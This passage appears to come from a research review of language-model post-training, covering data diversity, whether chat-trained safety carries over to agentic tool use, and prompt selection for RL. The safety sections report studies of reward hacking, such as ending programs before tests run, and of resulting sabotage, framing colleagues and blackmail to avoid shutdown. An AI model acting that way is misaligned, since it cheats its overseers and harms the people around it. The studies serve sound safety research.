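Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss of diversity to the source of its answers. They do not attribute it to overlap among the prompts. All 2.3 million answers came from two models, while the Instruct data drew on more sources. This fits the earlier finding that solutions from twelve models prepared a model for RL better than solutions from one. But Instruct differed in other ways too. Its data left out written reasoning and added tool calls, and its SFT started from the Think model. Both versions ended with about the same diversity, and the researchers conclude that the data affected when and how sharply diversity fell, but not its final level.

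Asking the Think model to answer without reasoning did not restore its variety. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did not hurt users. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the decline remained on HumanEval, compared with 83% on IFEval. RL-Zero's answers were diverse but much less accurate than Think's, with 50% to 61% correct on GSM8K compared with 93%.

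The RL-Zero runs, which used about 105,000 prompts each, allow a rough comparison of prompt domains. Training on instruction-following prompts kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and training on code kept 88%. On programming tasks, the code run kept 90% and a run on general prompts kept all of it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests of code allow less variety than other rewards do. Because the runs differed in both prompts and rewards, the comparison can't separate their effects.

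## Does safety training on chat prompts hold in other settings?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid misconduct such as deception or sabotage. Developers have mostly used chat prompts for this training, where the model can only write text. Many models now also act as agents, with tools that send money, change records or run code. An agent can carry out a harmful request through a tool call even if it would refuse the same request in chat.

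### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, once in plain chat and once with tools available. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. The last two columns count only the requests that a model had refused in chat.

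| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | The same, with safety instructions in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

A refusal in chat predicted somewhat safer behavior with tools. The table implies that Llama made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen, the figures were about 62% and 52%, so its refusals in chat predicted much less.

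Command R's low rate is not very reassuring, since it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts named the tools when tools were available, so their wording changed along with the setting. The researchers tested finished models, so they could not show that chat-only safety training caused the gap.

They looked for a cause inside the models. Each model has an internal signal associated with refusal, and in four of the five it was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

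Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a more direct mismatch in six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Sometimes a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. Even when the system message told the model to check that each action was authorized, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5% of the runs with harmful requests under that instruction. In a third of the runs, separate software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so some of the refusals may only have repeated that denial. The attempts were still unsafe, and blocking forbidden calls did not make the models attempt fewer.

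### Misconduct that chat training left in place

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned during RL to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking. For example, the models ended a program before its tests could run. They also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

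MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the models with RLHF on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the misalignment in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones. The result fits the mixture account, since RLHF on chat prompts doesn't penalize misconduct with tools.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the first part of the result, the spread from cheating to broader misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four open models on coding tasks with known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four learned to cheat in most settings. But the most misaligned of these models had an average misconduct rate of only 4% to 6% across six tests.

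In a second version, the prompts did not mention the loopholes, and the models learned about them from synthetic documents before RL. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model then framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials, though its average over the six tests was 12.8%. A repeat with another random seed gave 39% on the same test. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat in this version.

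Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Misalignment also stayed low when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from such prompts.

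Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same attitude before RL by training it on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. In conversation, the model spoke more favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so its stated attitude to cheating did not predict how learning to cheat would change it. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

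RL on a more varied set of coding tasks, with no hints or documents about loopholes, made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b cheat often on those tasks but caused almost no misconduct in other settings. Whether learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct therefore seems to depend on the model and the training setup. None of these experiments added RLHF on chat prompts afterwards, so they don't test whether this training leaves misalignment in agentic tasks.

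### Diluting bad data with good data

Dubiński and colleagues tested a related problem in supervised training, building on earlier work which showed that fine-tuning on insecure code could make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system message that asked for the answer as a Python string.

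Without the system message, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the message, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the message were 31.2% and 43.3%, and the rate without it stayed below 2.1%. Dubiński and colleagues call this dependence on the prompt conditional misalignment. Replacing most of the bad examples with good ones made little difference to GPT-4o when the prompt resembled the bad examples.

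The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the question about making money specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned.

Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python message, compared with 22.3% after mixed training. The 0.41% rate was still about ten times the rate without the message. The two training procedures used different amounts of data, so the comparison between them is not exact.

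### Does training on the model's own answers help?

On-policy training means training a model on its own answers, as in RL. Dubiński and colleagues approximated it with SFT. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B a system message asking for wrong answers and had them answer trivia questions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each model's 6,000 answers, with the same system message in every training prompt.

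When the message appeared again in the test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With a message asking for correct answers instead, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it does not work reliably.

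Including reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on Qwen's answers, was misaligned 18.4% of the time with the training message, but only 3.1% when those answers included Qwen's reasoning. This may be because the reasoning explains why a wrong answer is appropriate, so the model doesn't learn a general tendency to mislead. Conditional misalignment may also be weaker in RL, which includes reasoning and on-policy answers, but these experiments did not use RL.

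### Broader training or practice for the test?

MacDiarmid and colleagues list more diverse RLHF prompts among the remedies that worked. However, if the added prompts resemble the agentic tests, a better score could mean only that training now covers those situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, provides the best evidence on this objection.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used chat prompts without tools. In tests where the model acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system messages to the chat prompts, leaving the harmful requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for the requests, and there was always a human user, so the new prompts still differed greatly from the tests. Mixing them into RL made the model improve slightly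 but significantly faster on three agentic tests. This is evidence that the gain didn't come purely from practicing for the tests, though it doesn't show whether the tools or the system messages helped.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled the tests, and compared this with training on chat data in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma.

| Supervised training data | Misaligned behavior in agentic tests |
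|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that avoid misconduct | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, in chat | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

The advice data achieved this with 3 million tokens, while the largest set of test-like scenarios used about 85 million. It also gave the best result in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misalignment on the tests but not on held-out audit measures. The objection is therefore sound, since a developer can improve an agentic score by training on scenarios like the test and change little else. But chat prompts can also improve agentic behavior. Most of the advice data's benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote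 each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, so the content of the answers mattered more than the setting of the prompts.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two Qwen models on documents that explained the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats that demonstrated those principles. In tests where the model worked as a company's email agent and learned that it might be replaced, the rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When the models were fine-tuned on chats with written-out reasoning but not trained on the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

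The chats differed from these tests in setting, but the documents discussed self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the motives that the tests were designed to bring out. The result is therefore clearer evidence of transfer from chat to tool use than of transfer to new kinds of misconduct.

### Can variants of a few prompts replace more prompts?

Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests fixed and varied what surrounded them. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested whether superficial variants of a prompt can make up for having fewer distinct prompts. Each variant had the same text but was split into tokens differently. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on both harmful and harmless prompts to respond to each variant as the original model had responded to the normally tokenized prompt.

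Runs with fewer distinct prompts included added variants to keep the number of training samples the same, except for the run in the last row of the table. The tests used harmful requests altered to get past the model's refusals. The "other source" was a collection not used in training.

| Distinct prompts | Variants of each | Unsafe answers, same source as training | Unsafe answers, other source | Change in math score (GSM8K) |
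|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 39.4% | 32.4% | none |
| All | 8 | 2.2% | 16.1% | −7.5 points |
| Half | 16 | 5.7% | 20.1% | −7.3 |
| A quarter | 32 | 6.4% | 21.8% | −33.8 |
| An eighth | 64 | 20.6% | 39.9% | −25.9 |
| An eighth | 8 | 6.0% | 17.8% | −15.9 |

With a fixed number of samples, fewer distinct prompts made the model less robust. But the last row shows that losing prompts was not the only cause. With an eighth of the prompts, the model gave far fewer unsafe answers when each prompt had the usual eight variants than when each had 64, even though it trained on fewer samples. The extra variants apparently did harm. They also reduced the weight of each prompt's ordinary version in the training objective from a third to a seventeenth.

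That change in weight can't be the whole explanation. Wolf and colleagues used the same weights with a second objective, which matched the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Unsafe answers to requests from the training source then stayed between 1.3% and 1.6%, however few prompts they used. The need for distinct prompts therefore depends on the training method. The researchers ran each version only once, on one small model.

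### What a chat-only evaluation can show

A chat evaluation measures behavior on prompts like the ones it contains. Suppose a model gives 800 answers to the eight open-ended questions of Dubiński and colleagues, and none is misaligned. We can then be 95% confident that its rate of misaligned answers to those questions, in that format, is below about 0.4%. More answers would tighten this limit, but they would not measure the rate in other formats, such as the 22.3% found when GPT-4o had to answer as a Python string.

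Chat scores can also be a poor guide to which model is safer as an agent. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Command R refused fewer requests in chat than either, but made the fewest unsafe calls. Failures in chat are still worth fixing, but refusals there are only weak evidence of safer tool use, so a developer who plans to give a model tools has to test its tool calls.

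Agentic tests have the same limitation in a broader range of situations. Dubiński and colleagues note that evaluators who don't know what bad data a model was trained on are unlikely to guess the cues that bring the behavior back. Test results also become less informative when training includes similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

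## How should training prompts be selected and mixed?

A developer usually starts with more prompts than a training run can use, and many of them are duplicates, leaked test questions or problems the model can already solve. Recent open recipes give exact rules for turning these prompts into a training set, but their developers seldom test one rule while holding the others fixed.

### Collecting prompts and removing copies

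The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for coding and agent work. The team gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, all with checkable results, and kept nearly one million for RL.

Combining public datasets adds less variety than their sizes suggest. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million RL prompts to 20 original sources. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, counted 1,673,514 problems in 16 open math collections after removing repeats within each one. These problems had 1,197,691 distinct texts, so 28% of them repeated a problem from another collection.

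The Beam team treats two training prompts as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.95, measured on overlapping sequences of seven characters. CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), removes exact copies and can also remove near-duplicates. Its near-duplicate filter defaults to sequences of three characters and a threshold of 0.85. A separate filter compares embeddings, with a threshold of 0.92.

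These thresholds can't be interpreted without knowing the sequence length. If "sells 5" in the apple question becomes "sells 7", the two versions have a similarity of 0.74 on seven-character sequences and 0.89 on three-character ones. Beam's rule would keep both, and CuratorKIT's default, applied to the question alone, would remove one. Beam's rule is stricter with long prompts because one changed digit affects a smaller share of the text. Above about 280 characters, it would usually treat two prompts that differ by one digit as duplicates.

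Such variants are useful because a model can't answer both versions correctly by remembering one number. Instead of removing them, a developer can limit their combined weight. For software tasks, the Beam team limited the number of variants of each underlying code change. Neither source compares models trained with different thresholds.

CuratorKIT also records why it rejected each example, reduces overrepresented categories to a chosen share, and warns when a category has too few examples. Its documentation leaves testing of the quality filters to a companion study.

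### Removing benchmark questions

A benchmark question that leaks into the training data makes a model look better at new questions than it is. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 likely leaks when they compared RL datasets with 14 math benchmarks. Some of the datasets included benchmark collections.

*Olmo 3* (2025) follows the rule from Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's earlier recipe. It removes a training example that contains at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences, ignoring stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for models that handle images and video, uses 13-token sequences and treats any that occur in more than 20 training rows as template wording. It counts a match if the overlap is at least 50% excluding template wording or 90% including it, because a shared instruction could otherwise make two unrelated questions look alike.

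Word matching misses many benchmark leaks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, which used nine million SFT examples. A full search of those examples for shared eight-word phrases found 26 leaked pairs from math and science benchmarks. An embedding search, followed by manual review, found another 42.

Xin compared eight removal rules on the 16 math collections. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The first two result columns below cover collections and benchmark questions that Xin set aside for testing, and the last covers all 1.67 million problems.

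| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real leaks | Known leaks found | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact text | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| The same, or high word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Language-model judge, with fallback rules | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

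The judge gave the best balance, though "known leaks" includes only those the initial search found. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes by Xin's definition, which counts a benchmark problem with changed numbers as legitimate training data. That definition suits a developer who wants to keep useful prompts. But if the benchmark is meant to show that a model can solve new kinds of problem, training on its questions with different numbers undermines the test. The 0.80 rule removes less than 1% of the data, which may be worth losing for a cleaner test.

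### Labeling domain and setting

Labeling prompts can reveal similarities that text matching misses. In a set of 57,819 general prompts, the *Olmo 3* team found 1,284 mentions of Natsuki, a character from role-play requests. They limited each character to ten prompts. The Beam team worked with tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. They tagged the tasks using 182 subject areas, 244 task properties and 34 instruction styles, then used the tags and embeddings to remove tasks that shared a template.

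*NebulaExp-8B* describes a cheaper method, in which a large model and human annotators label a sample of prompts, and a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier trained on that sample labels the rest. The seven main categories include mathematics, code and safety, but they don't distinguish chat from tool use, so a prompt set could be balanced across all seven and still contain only chat requests.

### Filtering by pass rate

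Before measuring difficulty, developers try to remove faulty problems, because a problem with a wrong reference answer looks very hard. Chang and colleagues kept only the reasoning prompts that a stronger model solved at least once. The Beam team dropped math and science questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one.

The usual difficulty filter depends on the model's own success rate $p$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $p$ and its variance is

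$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The variance is highest, at 0.25, when $p=0.5$, and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The version of GRPO in *Olmo 3* doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the expected sum of squared advantages in a group of $G$ rollouts is $(G-1)p(1-p)$. By this measure, a prompt with $p=0.9$ provides 36% as much signal as one with $p=0.5$. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so $p$ matters mainly because it determines how often a group contains both right and wrong answers.

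Published filters differ mostly in how they treat prompts that the model never solves. The table includes *AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe for training agents.

| Recipe | Too easy | Never solved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B reasoning model | Solved in more than 62.5% of 8 attempts | Kept in the pool |
| Rufus-Air, reasoning | Solved more than 80% of the time | Dropped |
| Rufus-Air, programming | Solved in all 4 attempts | Kept |
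| Rufus-Air, following instructions | Solved in more than 80% of 8 attempts | Kept if a stronger model succeeds within 4 attempts |
| *AgentOmnia* | Solved more than 80% of the time | Kept |

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate on a prompt. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, so dropping every prompt left unsolved after four attempts would discard many that the model could learn from. Olmo 3's rule for removing easy prompts would also wrongly drop about 14% of those with a true success rate of 50%.

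*HybridResearcher* (2026), a paper on training research agents, provides the clearest test of filtering. With the same training recipe, a model trained on a curated subset scored 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for one trained on the full pool of 21,000 tasks. In the curated run, 71% of rollout groups contributed to updates, compared with 38% in the full-pool run. The curation was also meant to remove noisy data, so filtering by difficulty may not account for the whole gain.

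The success rates used to filter prompts may not have to come from the exact model being trained. *Olmo 3* compared training a model on prompts filtered by its own success rate with training it on prompts filtered by the success rate of a later, stronger version, and the results were similar.

### When filtering makes prompts more alike

Suppose a pool has 1,000 algebra and 1,000 geometry problems, and a filter keeps 600 algebra problems but only 60 geometry problems because the model can't yet solve most of the geometry. Algebra then makes up 91% of the set, and the effective number of domains falls from 2 to 1.4. Filtering each domain separately and setting the shares afterward avoids this. *AgentOmnia* applies a similar idea to difficulty, sampling evenly across levels up to the 80% limit so that no single level dominates.

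Filtering prompts so that answers can be scored reliably can have the same effect. The Beam team removed math and science questions that were multiple-choice, asked for a proof, had several answers, were not in English, or asked for an answer format other than a box. Each exclusion makes scoring easier, but together they leave only English questions with one short, boxed answer. In the Rufus-Air reasoning set, 83.5% of prompts ask for a boxed answer. Chang, Zhang and Wu's experiments, described earlier, suggest that such a set can teach a model to ignore requests for other formats.

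A fixed filter also becomes outdated as the model improves. The share of competitive programming problems that Beam solved reliably rose from about 10% at the start of RL to 70% at the end. Chang and colleagues therefore remeasured success at every step of reasoning RL. They sampled answers to 1,024 prompts and trained on 256 of those whose average reward was above zero and at most 0.8. Prompts that were too hard at first could enter training later, but the method generates four times as many rollouts as it uses.

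*Olmo 3* reports that sampling until each batch was full of groups with mixed rewards made training more stable. Either method can change the domain mixture during a run, since an easy domain loses prompts sooner. A developer who wants fixed shares has to fill a quota for each domain.

### Varying templates and setting the mixture

For terminal tasks, the Beam team varied the tone and level of detail of the instructions. For programming problems, it chose Python or C++ at random and sometimes let the model run code. The team reports that varying tone and detail helped keep generated tasks from becoming too similar, but it does not report the effect on the trained model. The controlled studies by Tang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues provide better evidence for varied templates.

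Some uniformity is useful. *Olmo 3* found that using one format for all tool definitions and calls was crucial for stable tool use. It is sensible to vary the wording that users control but keep the formats that software has to read constant.

To choose a supervised mixture, the same team started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding instruction-following prompts built around personas raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Each addition made the dataset larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of size. For preference training, which used a fixed number of examples, the team's handmade mixtures did better than nearly uniform sampling. Adding code prompts lowered the code scores, so a domain's share of prompts doesn't reliably predict how much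 the model will improve in that domain.

The final RL set for the reasoning models had about 105,000 prompts, with 29% each for math and instruction following, 22% for code and 20% for general chat. In a test, training only on instruction-following prompts improved IFEval scores but made open-ended answers worse. Training on the mixture produced about the same IFEval scores without making open-ended answers worse.

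A domain's share of the training mix also depends on whether the developer counts examples or tokens. In Rufus-Air's supervised data, math and coding-agent tasks make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the tokens that contribute to the loss.

Trying many mixtures takes a lot of compute, and Luo and colleagues' predictor could help screen supervised fine-tuning runs. It used dataset statistics and a 100-step trial to predict the final score, and was within three points in 95% of 370 test runs.

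### Choosing the order

According to *NebulaExp-8B*, DeepSeek-R1 set an early pattern in 2025: a small supervised stage, RL for reasoning, further training on selected answers, then general RL. Chang and colleagues' Rufus-Air recipe has eight stages, broadly ordered from rewards that are hard to exploit to those that are easier to exploit, with reasoning and programming first and RLHF last. They don't compare the full order with alternatives, and they note that it doesn't protect gains from earlier stages.

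Beam's RL run changed its mixture five times. Between 26% and 52% of the way through, it used only math, science and competitive programming, followed by a phase of only software engineering. Scores in the domains left out of each phase held steady. A web-search score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before any search tasks entered RL, though the supervised stage had already covered every training domain. No run kept the mixture constant for comparison, and studies comparing training orders, described in an earlier section, disagree about which is best.

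### Holding out templates, domains and settings

If a developer sets aside random rows for testing, nearly every template and domain in the test set will also appear in training. CuratorKIT's built-in split works this way because it shuffles the examples first. To test generalization to new templates, domains or settings, a developer has to set aside whole templates, domains or settings before training. Public datasets share sources, so holding out a whole source is safer than relying on dataset names to keep training and test data separate.

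The developer should test the model on the same held-out questions in both a training template and a held-out template, before and after training. If accuracy rises from 50% to 70% in the training template and from 50% to 62% in the held-out one, 8 of the 20 points gained did not carry over. At least one held-out template should ask for an answer format that training never used. As in the earlier format experiments, the developer should score the requested field and the whole response separately.

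*Olmo 3* includes a test of whether RL on some types of instruction constraint improves performance on others. The RL prompts used types from IFEval, while the IFBench test contained unseen ones. RL raised the 7B reasoning model's IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2 and its IFBench score from 28.3 to 41.6. The gains were about equal, so the improvement was not limited to the types used in training.

### A worked example

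In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 rows, mostly math, and enough compute for 375 training steps with 128 prompts each, or 48,000 draws. The developer chooses a mixture of half math, a quarter code and a quarter instruction following, and holds out logic puzzles as an unseen domain.

| Stage | Math | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rows | 80,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
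| Exact copies removed | 24,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 21,000 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 35,000 |
| Benchmark and faulty questions removed | 20,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Test questions set aside | 19,500 | 5,500 | 3,500 | 0 | 28,500 |
| Pass-rate filter applied | 8,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Draws during training | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 48,000 |
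| Average uses of each prompt | 3 | 4.8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The developer can reach the chosen shares by setting the sampling rates, without discarding math prompts. The overall reuse factor is 4, and even the instruction prompts are used well under 25 times, a level of reuse that did no significant harm in Tan and colleagues' math experiments.

The developer also writes 16 templates and uses 12 for training, choosing one at random for each draw, so a math question drawn three times will usually appear in three different templates. The other four are for testing, and one of them requires an answer format that the 12 never use. The 500 test questions from each training domain measure performance on new questions and templates, and the 2,000 puzzles measure performance in a new domain.

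### Which practices have been tested?

In this table, "controlled" means that researchers varied the practice and compared the trained models.

| Practice | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exact copies before splitting the data | Indirect | Keeps copies of test questions out of training |
| A particular near-duplicate threshold | Customary | No comparison of trained models in these recipes |
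| Using a judge to find benchmark questions | Indirect | Xin checked the matches but trained no models |
| Labeling domain and setting | Customary | Needed for setting shares and holding out groups |
| Filtering out uninformative prompts | Controlled | *HybridResearcher*, though the filter may have removed other faults too |
| A particular upper limit, such as 62.5% or 80% | Customary | Recipes differ without comparing the limits |
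| Measuring difficulty again during training | Indirect | More stable training in *Olmo 3* |
| Training on several templates | Controlled | Tang and colleagues measured accuracy in varied templates |
| Mixing domains | Controlled | *Olmo 3* and several earlier studies |
| Exact RL domain shares | Customary | Developers choose them from short trial runs and judgment |
| Training in stages | Controlled | The best order varies between studies |
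| Keeping the reuse factor at 25 or below | Controlled | Tan and colleagues, on math only |
| Holding out templates, domains and settings | Indirect | Tests on familiar prompts missed failures elsewhere |

Adding variety also takes work, because every new answer format needs a check that accepts all correct ways of writing an answer. Even with boxed answers, the Beam team had to extend its math checker to handle European interval notation and answers such as `sqrt(13)`. New domains can require entirely different scoring. For office tasks that produced reports and spreadsheets, the team wrote a separate rubric for each task and used a judge model with tools to inspect the files. An additional quality check kept only about 42% of the generated tasks.

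Held-out tests require extra compute because the developer has to run them on both the original model and the trained one. *Olmo 3* reports spending 10% to 20% of its compute budget on evaluation while developing the 7B reasoning recipe.
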